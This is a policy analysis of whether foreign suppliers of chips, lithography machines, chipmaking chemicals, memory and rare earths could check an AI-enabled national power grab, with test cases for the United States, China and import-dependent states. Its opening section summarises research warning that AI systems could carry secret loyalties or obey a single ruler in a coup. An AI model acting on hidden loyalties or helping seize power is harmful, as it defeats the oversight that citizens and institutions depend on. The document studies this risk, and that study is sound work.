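# Cross-border supply-chain dependence as an external check on national power grabs

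## What does it mean for foreign suppliers to check a ruler?

A power grab is an illegal or unconstitutional seizure or extension of control over a state, by insiders or outsiders. In a military coup, officers send troops to occupy key buildings and announce a new government. In a self-coup, a leader already in office dissolves the legislature and the courts, or packs them with loyalists until they no longer restrain the leader. Either way, the person taking power has needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must carry out decrees and workers must keep turning up, and all of them can refuse.

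Artificial intelligence may make it matter less if soldiers, police and officials refuse to cooperate, because a ruler with AI systems that do their work needs fewer people at home. But these systems run on specialised chips in data centres, and no country makes the most advanced chips without machines, chemicals or minerals from abroad. Many governments own little computing capacity and rent it from foreign companies. A ruler who stops depending on citizens may therefore come to depend on foreign suppliers, who could in principle stop selling. Whether that would stop or reverse a power grab is an open question. Foreign leverage might instead push rulers towards autarky (economic self-sufficiency) and leave them harder to influence than before.

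### Why rulers have needed people

A minority of an army can carry out a coup even when the majority would prefer it to fail. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson explains how, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and do not want to shoot one another, so the plotters try to convince the army that they have already won. They capture a radio station, claim the backing of senior generals, and wait. If nobody contradicts them, they do win, because the soldiers who oppose the coup do not know that they are the majority.

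Governing after a coup is harder than seizing power. Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana met such widespread discontent that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic one. A leader carrying out a self-coup also needs people's cooperation, but over years. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the middle of the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers called it authoritarian, although nobody can point to the day it changed. A leader who takes power this gradually needs supporters for each step and has to give them reasons.

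*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the AI strategy research institute Forethought, argues that AI could remove this constraint. It describes three dangers. AI systems in the army or the civil service could be openly loyal to the head of state alone. Developers could build in a secret loyalty that nobody else detects until the military is already using the systems. A handful of people could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses any human at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

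The army is the clearest case. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution, and Davidson thinks a president who asked them for help with a self-coup would not get much. If robots replace soldiers, their loyalty will depend on whoever writes their instructions, and Davidson thinks current law might well permit instructions to obey only the commander-in-chief. Davidson also thinks a tenth of an automated force could be enough for a self-coup if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Once AI can also run offices and factories, strikes and civil disobedience become much less effective, which makes the Ghanaian ending less likely.

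All this assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when the report came out, and the report accepts that full automation "won't happen overnight". In the meantime, a ruler relies on both people and machines, and so depends on the firms that keep the machines supplied. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, but every copy needs hardware, so a ruler can run only as many as the available hardware allows.

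One of the report's proposals for prevention directly involves foreign suppliers. Countries could share decisions over AI by formal agreement, as the United States, Britain and Canada did for nuclear weapons in the wartime Quebec Agreement. Or they could share them informally, by supporting advanced AI development and the computing supply chain in several countries at once. It is harder to explain how the informal approach would restrain anyone, and the explanation starts with an older question about trade.

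### How trade becomes leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic logic in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). *International Power* (Liu and Yang, 2025) summarises his argument that trade can create dependence, influence and even domination. Every sovereign state controls its borders and has authority over its own citizens and firms, so it can interrupt trade or threaten to. Both sides lose when trade stops, but the side that can more easily do without it has power over the other.

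Suppose a small country buys 60 per cent of its fuel from a large neighbour, which earns 2 per cent of its export income from the sale. If the trade stopped, the neighbour would have a quarter of weaker earnings, while the small country would be short of heating fuel in winter. But the neighbour would lose most of its power over the small country if that country could buy the same fuel elsewhere within a week at a slightly higher price.

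Liu and Yang's measure includes both considerations. It compares how much each country in a pair relies on imports from the other, and gives less weight to goods whose buyers readily switch sellers when prices change (goods with a high trade elasticity). A country that supplies a large share of another's wheat may therefore have less power over it than one that sells it a small amount of machinery that only one firm knows how to build.

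Hirschman also described a *supply effect*, in which a state can use trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, making it harder to coerce. A ruler who expects trade to be disrupted can therefore prepare while it is still flowing. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Barry Eichengreen finds the same behaviour today in the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and the stockpiling of rare earths, seventeen metallic elements used in strong magnets, lasers and electronics.

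Hirschman's account deals with two countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) adds the network around them. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. In many global networks, most ties come to run through a few nodes, called hubs. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a newcomer gains most by joining the system that everyone else already uses, and a central system costs less to run. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that wanted to avoid it had few alternatives.

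A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In a supply chain, a chokepoint is a step controlled by so few suppliers that they can deny others access to it.

Besides having the hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. The United States had many of the internet's hubs and used them heavily for surveillance, but it lacked the legal means to make its internet companies cut other countries off. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could use SWIFT against anyone only when its member states agreed unanimously. Some trades have no hub, such as oil, which comes from so many sellers that no single point controls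 the market.

These findings are about banking and the internet. In 2019, Farrell and Newman had only anecdotal evidence about physical supply chains, so their theory alone does not establish that the makers of chips or chipmaking tools hold the same kind of power. Whether they do depends on who makes what and how long others would need to learn to make it.

Governments that face a supply cutoff may try to reduce their dependence on foreigners. In 2014, amid Western threats to cut Russia off from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that countries were looking for ways to depend less on the dollar, and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". After the United States moved in 2018 to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chip manufacturers. Liu and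 Yang find that, across countries, governments respond to worsening relations by adjusting their trade to build up power for the disputes they expect.

### Supporters and machinery

Foreign pressure can work on a ruler in two ways. *Pressure through supporters* means sanctions that make the people a ruler relies on poorer or more afraid, so that they desert. For example, a foreign government freezes the generals' bank accounts, and the generals start looking for a new president. *Denial of inputs* means withholding goods or services that the ruler's own machinery needs to grow or keep working. If a foreign manufacturer stops shipping spare parts, for instance, the police drones may no longer fly a year later.

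AI weakens pressure through supporters and strengthens denial of inputs. Pressure through supporters works only if the ruler has supporters with something to lose and would fall if they left. Each time an AI system replaces an officer or official, there is one fewer person for sanctions to frighten. Forethought considers the extreme case, in which a coup leader goes on to replace all human helpers, including the closest allies. That ruler would have no inner circle for travel bans to target. Denial of inputs becomes more powerful because a state that runs more of its work on chips depends more on the suppliers of those chips.

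Denial is not clearly the better tool, because a frightened general can act in an afternoon, while a shortage of parts may take years to hurt. Most historical experience of sanctions also comes from governments that relied on people, so it is a good guide to how sanctions would affect a ruler whose government is partly automated, but a poor guide once the government is fully automated.

A single measure will often harm both a ruler's material capacity and the ruler's political position. For example, a foreign government could impose an export control (a legal ban or licence requirement on selling a good, service or technology abroad) on AI chips. This would slow the ruler's data centres and lose money for the business owners who had invested in them. How much the data centres suffer depends on how long the installed chips last, while the political harm depends on whether business owners still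 have any influence.

### Four conditions for a working check

Plenty of rulers import things that they would hate to lose, and go on ruling as they please. For a dependence to work as a check, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The ruler needs the input in order to take power or to keep it.
2. The ruler cannot replace it in time, whether by making it, smuggling it or buying it elsewhere.
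3. The suppliers can withhold it, and will do so over the ruler's conduct at home.
4. The loss arrives before the ruler's power is secure, and it ends if the ruler backs down.

Foreign suppliers can check a ruler only if they provide the tools the ruler needs to take or hold power. A ban on luxury cars hurts the people who drive them but leaves the surveillance system running. How much the ruler still needs also matters. If a tenth of an automated army is enough for a coup, a ruler who has received that tenth can succeed even after suppliers cancel the rest of the order.

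Replacement and timing together amount to a race, which a little notation makes easier to see. Let *d* be the delay between the start of the power grab and the cut-off, and *b* the time from the cut-off until the machinery begins to fail. Let *r* be the replacement time, also counted from the cut-off, and *s* the time from the start of the power grab until the ruler's power is secure. The loss arrives in time only if

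*d* + *b* < *s*, and *b* < *r*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the suppliers take six months to agree and that the ruler's stocks and installed machines last two years after the cut-off. The shortage then arrives after thirty months. That is too late to affect a ruler who needs one year to secure power, but it would affect one who needs five years, unless a substitute is ready within two years of the cut-off. A ruler who sees the cut-off coming will start on the substitute early, and each month of head start reduces *r* by a month. The responses of China and Russia matter so much to the argument because ten years of warning gives a target time to work on substitutes before any cut-off.

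Suppliers' ability to check a ruler depends on the kind of power grab. A military coup can be over in days, faster than any interruption of trade can work, so suppliers could matter only beforehand, by making the plotters expect a shortage, or afterwards, while the new rulers are still establishing control. A self-coup gives suppliers years, but no obvious moment to act. A leader appoints one friendly judge, then another, and each appointment alone looks like a poor reason for a foreign company to abandon a large customer.

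The sender (the state that imposes a sanction or export control) must also be willing to act. Farrell and Newman chose their cases because they bear on nuclear proliferation, terrorism and rivalry between great powers, which all affect the sender's own security. Checking a power grab takes more will, because the sender must give up trade over what a foreign ruler has done to the courts and voters of the ruler's own state.

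A supplier does not always decide for itself whether to sell. Under an extraterritorial rule, one state restricts what firms in other states may sell. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, including some with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that America was not the world's "economic policeman". A supplier can therefore end up cutting off a customer its own government wanted to keep, or selling to one its own public wants punished.

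The last requirement, that the loss should end if the ruler backs down, is easy to overlook. A ruler who expects the cut-off to continue regardless has no reason to give way and some reason to hurry. A permanent cut-off may still wear down the machinery, but the suppliers then rely entirely on that damage and give up the chance to bargain.

### Three test cases

Applying the same four conditions leads to different conclusions in different countries. Three cases cover most of the range: a power grab in the United States, one in China, and one in a state that imports or rents most of its computing.

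The stakes are highest in the American case. Forethought warns that the leaders of a coup in the country at the frontier of AI, which it took to be the United States in 2025 and possibly China later, could come to dominate the rest of the world. An American ruler would also be harder for foreign suppliers to check, because so many of the hubs that Farrell and Newman describe are American. Whoever seized power in Washington would gain authority over those hubs and over the agencies that can order firms to cut foreigners off, and so could retaliate. But West European allies are among the few who control important nodes or could plausibly set up alternatives. They have tolerated American extraterritorial pressure partly because of shared democratic values, and a power grab would remove that reason.

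China already has one-party rule, so a power grab there would more likely extend existing control than change the government. For instance, one leader might turn the country into a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which power rests with one person rather than with the party or the army as an institution. Foreign governments already restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China because of military and technological rivalry, so they could not withhold the same goods again in response to a power grab. A Chinese leader also has little reason to believe that restraint at home would bring those goods back, which weakens the suppliers' leverage even where China does depend on them.

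Most of the world's governments are in or near the third position. They clearly need foreign computing, and few of them could build a replacement within a decade. It is less certain that the suppliers would act against a ruler, because the ruler may be a valued ally or a good customer of the government whose companies own the machines. Dependence gives that foreign government influence over who rules, which it may use to keep the ruler in place.

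## What must a country buy abroad to make AI chips?

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to do the vast numbers of multiplications that AI models require. Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most of them, owns no chip factory. Its Blackwell accelerator, which went on sale in late 2024, combines two large processor chips with eight stacks of memory. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all contribute to making it. A ruler who wanted to make Blackwells entirely at home could replace some of those contributions fairly easily, but replacing others might take a decade.

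### Design software and blank wafers

Blackwell's two processor chips contain 208 billion transistors (tiny electrical switches), far too many for anyone to place by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do, and design software works out where the transistors and wires go. Three companies have around three-quarters of the market for this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both based in California, and Siemens EDA, which belongs to the German company Siemens but works largely from the United States. Installed copies do not wear out, so a design team could keep working at first after a cut-off. But every design has to follow the rules of the factory that will make it, and factories and software companies revise those rules together for each new manufacturing process. A team with old software would gradually lose the ability to design for new factories.

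The United States is stronger in design than in any other step. According to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, companies headquartered there made 53.4 per cent of the world's chip sales in 2025. That share overstates what the country can manufacture, because an Nvidia chip made in a Taiwanese factory counts as an American sale.

Chipmaking starts with wafers, discs of extremely pure silicon 30 centimetres across. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's supply. GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea make most of the rest, and GlobalWafers opened a plant in Texas in 2025. Wafers give suppliers little leverage, because several governments would have to act together to cut a country off. Wafers also keep well in storage, so a shortage would take a long time to hurt.

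### Printing the circuits

A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers, repeating the same cycle for each one. The *Annual Report 2025* of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, describes the steps. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern from a stencil, called a mask, onto the resist. After the factory bakes and develops the resist, reactive gases etch away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The factory may also fire ions into the silicon to change its electrical properties, and it strips off the remaining resist before starting the next layer. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

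A factory can choose between suppliers for deposition and etching machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan sell most of them. Tokyo Electron also makes about nine-tenths of the machines that apply and develop photoresist. China's own toolmakers are stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that they make about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

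Lithography decides how small the features of a chip can be. Engineers estimate the limit with a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

*CD* = *k*₁ × λ / *NA*

*CD* is the smallest feature the machine can print, λ is the wavelength of its light, and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics gather. *k*₁ stands for everything else about the process, and 0.3 is close to its practical limit for a single exposure. At that value, the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and an *NA* of 1.35, can print features of about 43 nanometres. A standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an *NA* of 0.33, can print features of about 12 nanometres.

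A factory without EUV can print features finer than 43 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times with different masks. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so fewer of the chips work. Factories with EUV still use DUV machines for most of a chip's layers and save EUV for the finest. ASML has no competitors in EUV, but Nikon and Canon of Japan compete with it in DUV.

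### Why EUV machines are hard to copy

The light is difficult to make. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, a generator sends 50,000 droplets of tin a second into a chamber, where a laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The German firm TRUMPF supplies the laser, which, with its amplifiers, produces up to 40 kilowatts.

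Air and glass both absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The German optics company ZEISS makes the mirrors, and says that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be about 0.1 millimetres high. A ZEISS manager told World of Photonics that a latest-generation mirror takes more than a year to make, and that more than 1,000 scientists and technicians make and measure the mirrors. In the newest machines, the projection optics alone have more than 40,000 parts.

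Even such a mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. If the light bounces off ten surfaces on its way to the wafer, 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3 per cent, arrives. If a rival's mirrors were only slightly worse, reflecting 65 per cent, 1.3 per cent would arrive, less than half as much. The rival's machine would then need roughly twice as long for each exposure unless its light source were twice as bright.

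The stages, which carry the wafer and the mask, have to be fast and precise. A standard EUV machine processes 220 wafers an hour, or one about every 16 seconds. In that time it prints close to a hundred fields, keeping the movements of the wafer and mask synchronised to within a fraction of a nanometre.

ASML buys roughly 80 per cent of its parts and materials from about 5,100 suppliers. Many parts come from a single supplier because using a second would cost too much. Zeiss is its only supplier of optics, and ASML warns investors that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease" to be able to do business. Someone who stole the plans for the whole machine would still have to find firms able to make the parts. ASML also makes equipment in the United States, including at the San Diego site of Cymer, a light-source company it bought in 2013.

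The Dutch government controls the export of EUV machines, Germany could withhold the mirrors, and the United States could withhold components of the light source, so each has something close to a veto over new machines. This makes it easier to deny the machines to China than to an American ruler, who could answer a Dutch embargo by withholding parts that ASML needs for all its other customers.

### Service, spare parts and remote disabling

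A country that already has EUV machines still depends on ASML. Tin fouls the mirror nearest the plasma, and other parts of the light source wear out, so customers regularly need replacement parts and engineers who can fit them. ASML keeps EUV engineers near its customers, for example in Chandler, Arizona. Upgrades and maintenance brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

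Older machines are less demanding. About 95 per cent of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, including nearly all of a model from the early 1990s. But keeping that model running has required redesigning circuit boards whose components nobody makes any more. A factory that lost ASML's help could take parts from its spare machines for a while, and could probably keep DUV machines running longer than EUV machines.

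Governments can withhold service as well as machines. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) reports that American officials pressed the Dutch to stop maintaining some equipment that ASML had already sold to China. The same year, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its wider licence requirement also covered servicing and specific spare parts for less advanced machines. Dutch MPs have since asked Sjoerdsma (2026), the minister for foreign trade, whether the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would bar ASML from servicing machines in China.

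It is less clear whether ASML could stop a machine at once from a distance. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely force its EUV machines to shut off (carried in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* carried the same Bloomberg story, so it is not a second confirmation. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked about it. The company does state publicly that its software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems, which makes a remote stop technically plausible, but nobody has demonstrated one in public.

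More detail about monitoring came out in June 2026, after Bloomberg reported that American officials feared an EUV machine had reached China. An ASML spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* that the company had never sent China an EUV machine or any component specially designed for one. The same article relays Bloomberg's account of an internal ASML presentation, which reportedly lists 314 EUV machines running worldwide and none in China. According to the presentation, the machines are in constant contact with ASML, and customers cannot move one without its help. The Dutch government neither confirmed nor disputed these details. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* that there was no ground for enforcement at that time and declined to discuss individual companies.

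If the anonymous sources are right, a shut-off would stop a factory from making new chips within minutes, but the accelerators already in a ruler's data centres would keep running long afterwards. The shut-off would also harm the factory's other customers. It is better suited to the case Bloomberg described, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, than to a self-coup, because the aim in an invasion is to keep the invader from capturing production.

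### Chemicals

A chip factory would stop without fresh chemicals even if all its machines worked. Photoresist is probably the hardest of these chemicals to replace. Japanese companies, chiefly JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, make about 90% of the world's supply and an even larger share of the grades used in EUV lithography.

Chip factories use so little photoresist that the market is worth only a few billion dollars a year, compared with about $800 billion of chip sales in 2025. A newcomer would have to spend years mastering a difficult product to win part of a small market. An ordinary company has little reason to try, though a government that feared losing its supply might fund the attempt even if it were unprofitable.

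The strictest grades of chipmaking chemicals allow only a few parts per trillion of metal impurities. In early 2019, a contaminated batch of photoresist ruined many wafers at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC expected to lose about $550 million in revenue that quarter as a result.

A substitute resist must work with a factory's other production steps as well as being pure enough. A factory tunes its exposure times, baking temperatures and etching to one resist, so it has to run test wafers with any new one, adjust the other steps and check that the finished chips last. This process, called qualification, commonly takes many months and can take more than a year. Each factory has to do it separately, so a resist that works in one plant may still be unusable in another.

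These materials are needed only in small volumes, but some can't be stockpiled for long. A ruler could store enough wafers to last for years, while most resists keep for only about six months to a year in cold storage, and some for less. An embargo on chemicals could therefore stop a chip factory sooner than an embargo on machines, even though the chemicals cost far less.

The same reasoning applies to some gases and acids but not to others. Two small Japanese firms, Stella Chemifa and Morita, have long dominated the market for the purest hydrogen fluoride, which chip factories use for etching and cleaning. It was one of three chemicals covered when Japan tightened export controls on South Korea in 2019. Lost supplies of neon, which DUV lasers need, proved much easier to replace. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Prices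 jumped when the Ukrainian plants stopped, but chip factories drew on their stocks, recycled more and found other sellers. China also has some leverage over materials because it refines most of the world's gallium and germanium.

### Processor, memory and package

TSMC makes Blackwell's processor chips. It earned about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and only Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States have comparable processes. All three buy from largely the same toolmakers, so equipment cannot explain TSMC's lead. Much of that lead comes from experience in combining hundreds of manufacturing steps so that most of the chips work. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching volume production takes five to seven years, with no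 shortcuts.

The processor also needs memory fast enough to keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips linked by thousands of vertical connections, which move data far faster than ordinary memory can. Three companies sell practically all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33 and Micron at 18. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American but makes its HBM mainly in Asia. The Chinese company CXMT has 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the type of chip stacked in HBM, up from 4 per cent a year earlier, but it is not listed among the sellers of HBM.

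Packaging connects a chip to the rest of the computer, ordinarily through a small board that the chip sits on. Blackwell's two processor chips and eight memory stacks have to exchange data much faster than such a board allows, so TSMC first mounts them side by side on a layer of extremely fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work worldwide, and does it in Taiwan. The board underneath contains an insulating film, almost all of which comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

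Assembling the server is the least exclusive step. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Quanta do most of it, but they have plants in Mexico and Texas as well as in Asia, and many countries have electronics factories that could learn the work.

### What American factories make now

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has made chips with its 4-nanometre process since late 2024. (The figure now names a generation of technology and doesn't measure anything on the chip.) Blackwell uses a version of that process, so the United States can already make Blackwell's processor chips. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, the first batches for Nvidia, Apple and AMD went to Taiwan for packaging.

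TSMC's newer processes reach Arizona later. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, needs the 3-nanometre process, which is due to start volume production there in the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). TSMC is increasing output of its newest process in production, at 2 nanometres, only at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

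Intel is the exception, because it develops and runs its most advanced process, 18A, in the United States. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, puts the limit of Intel's 18A line in Arizona at around 40,000 wafers a month, against perhaps 90,000 for TSMC's 2-nanometre process by the end of the year. Both figures are rough estimates that neither company has confirmed. Intel has long made most of its wafers for its own processors, so a ruler who wanted accelerators from it would have to wait while engineers adapted the designs.

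In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, including packaging plants, while also building 13 more advanced factories in Taiwan. It expects the completed Arizona site to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* projects that the United States will have 28 per cent of the world's advanced logic manufacturing by 2032, and SemiMedia cites a TrendForce estimate of the same share by 2030.

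These shares are a poor measure of what an American ruler would need, because a modest share of world production could be enough for one government's own use. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a ruler could claim 10,000 wafers a month from factories in Arizona, that each wafer holds 60 processor chips of Blackwell's size, and that half of the chips work. With two chips in each accelerator, that would make 150,000 accelerators a month, enough to fill several large data centres a year.

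But those accelerators would also need 1.2 million stacks of HBM a month, and the United States makes none in volume. *Fab Tracker February 2026* projects that Micron's new memory factory in Boise, Idaho, will start up in 2027 and its New York site in 2030. An American ruler could use ordinary memory instead, which would make the accelerators slower, or take over Intel's packaging lines in New Mexico. For the next year or two, though, South Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging look like tighter limits on the ruler than the processor chips do.

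Seizing a foreign company's factory would not give a country all of the company's abilities either. TSMC's plants in Arizona run manufacturing processes that the company develops in Taiwan, and they need Dutch service and Japanese chemicals. If seized, they might keep making 4-nanometre chips for some time, but they would not receive TSMC's next process.

The table shows what factories in each country could do in 2026, whoever owns them. "Partly" means the country makes some of what it needs but still imports the most advanced kinds or much of the volume.

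| Step | United States | China | State that imports or rents most of its computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Yes | Partly, mainly for older processes | No |
| Wafers | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Lithography machines | Components, but no complete advanced machine | A few DUV machines; no EUV in production | No |
| Etching and deposition machines | Yes | Partly, with many steps covered | No |
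| Photoresists and pure gases | Partly; relies on Japan for many advanced resists | Partly; weakest in advanced resists | Some gases at most |
| Advanced processor chips | Yes, at TSMC's 4-nanometre process and Intel's 18A | Partly, in limited numbers with DUV machines | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | Not in volume; Micron's Boise factory due in 2027 | No measurable share of world sales | No |
| Advanced packaging | Partly, mainly at Intel | Partly | Rarely; some package simpler chips |
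| Server assembly | Yes, with imported parts | Yes | Sometimes, with imported parts |

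## What did China's rare-earth controls achieve?

American chip factories get most of the foreign goods they need from allies, none of which has yet tried withholding them from the United States. But in April 2025 China began restricting exports of seven rare earths, and within weeks some car plants in the United States and Europe ran short of magnets. The American and Chinese governments have bargained over the restrictions ever since, and the result is the best recent evidence of what a foreign supplier can get out of the United States.

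### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but seldom in concentrations worth mining. An ore usually contains many of them, and they are so alike chemically that separating them is harder than digging them up. A separation plant dissolves the concentrated ore and mixes the solution with an oily solvent, which takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. The plant lets the two liquids settle apart and repeats the process.

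Suppose each round multiplies the ratio of the wanted element to its neighbour by 1.5. Starting from equal amounts, the ratio after *n* rounds is 1.5ⁿ. A purity of 99.9 per cent means a ratio of 999 to 1, so

*n* ≥ ln 999 / ln 1.5 ≈ 17.03,

or 18 rounds. Real plants need far more, often hundreds of tanks in a row, because they also have to recover the neighbour and separate the other elements. Much of the knowledge of how to run those tanks comes from experience with a particular ore.

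Another plant turns the purified oxide into metal and melts it with iron and boron. A magnet factory grinds the alloy to powder, lines up the grains in a magnetic field, presses them and bakes them into a solid (sintering). Neodymium and praseodymium give the magnet its strength. A little dysprosium or terbium keeps it from weakening when a motor gets hot.

The International Energy Agency estimates in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of sintered magnets, compared with about half of the magnets in 2005. A country with its own mine can therefore still depend on China for refining and magnets. Until April 2025 the only large American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, sold much of its concentrate to a Chinese buyer.

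### What an automated state would need

Strong magnets let an electric motor be small and light for the force it produces. Robot joints, drone propellers and the fins that steer guided missiles all need such motors. Missiles also use samarium-cobalt magnets, which tolerate more heat than neodymium magnets.

In chip factories, rare-earth magnets help move the stages of lithography machines, and yttrium coatings protect the inside of etching machines from reactive gases. In data centres, the magnets turn fans and position the reading heads of hard disks. Erbium amplifies the light in long-distance optical cables. China has also restricted exports of gallium, used in radar and power electronics; germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre; and antimony, used in ammunition and infrared sensors.

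An AI accelerator itself contains hardly any rare earths, so an embargo would not disable chips a ruler has already installed. It would do more to slow production of new robots, drones and missiles.

A ruler might not need very many magnets, though. If a humanoid robot contained three kilograms of them and a small drone 50 grams (both figures are invented), a force of 50,000 robots and a million drones would need 200 tonnes. China sent the United States 512 tonnes in August 2026 alone, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). A ruler willing to take magnets from carmakers could equip such a force even if imports fell substantially, as long as American factories could build the motors.

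### The controls from 2023 to 2026

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024 it generally banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States. The same notice also banned exports of any dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users.

China imposed the rare-earth controls on 4 April 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Exporters needed a licence for each sale of samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium or yttrium, and of magnets containing them. Officials could delay any shipment by not processing the licence application, although China did not ban the trade.

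On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They added five elements (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) and covered processing equipment and technology. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would require foreign exporters to get Chinese approval for dual-use goods containing even trace amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. A German firm that put a Chinese magnet into a chipmaking tool might have had to get Beijing's approval before selling the tool to a factory in Texas. The United States had long applied the same kind of extraterritorial rule to chips.

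According to ChemRadar, a service that tracks chemical regulation, another clause covered goods and services that were not on any control list. Exporters would have needed a licence to sell them if they knew that a foreign rare-earth mine, separation plant or magnet factory would use them. The clause would have lengthened the replacement time, because new plants abroad often rely on Chinese equipment and engineers.

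Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff the next day. On 30 October Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in South Korea and agreed a truce under which China suspended the October controls for a year. It also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

Neither suspension has become permanent. On 9 November 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce extended the first by two months, to 10 January 2027, and gave no further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Ten days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen but reached no new agreement on rare earths. On 24 November the ministry extended the second suspension to 27 January 2027 but kept the ban on sales to the American military, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)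 reports.

| Chinese measure | Announced | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | Yes |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | No, until at least 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | Yes |
| Five more rare earths, processing technology and foreign-made goods | October 2025 | No, until at least 10 January 2027 |

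The licensing requirements China introduced in April 2025 matter most here because they cover dysprosium and terbium. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would issue general licences to American users, and called this the "de facto removal" of controls in place since 2023. A year later, exporters of the seven elements covered by the April 2025 requirements still had to apply case by case, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

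### Effects on trade, factories and prices

The April controls caused a shortage. Magnet exports to the United States fell to 46 tonnes in May 2025, 93 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Chinese customs figures. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and the IEA reports that some slowed production or temporarily closed plants. The delay between cut-off and damage (*b* in the first section) was a matter of weeks. Few embargoes on an industrial material work so quickly. This one did because carmakers held small stocks and had almost nowhere else to buy.

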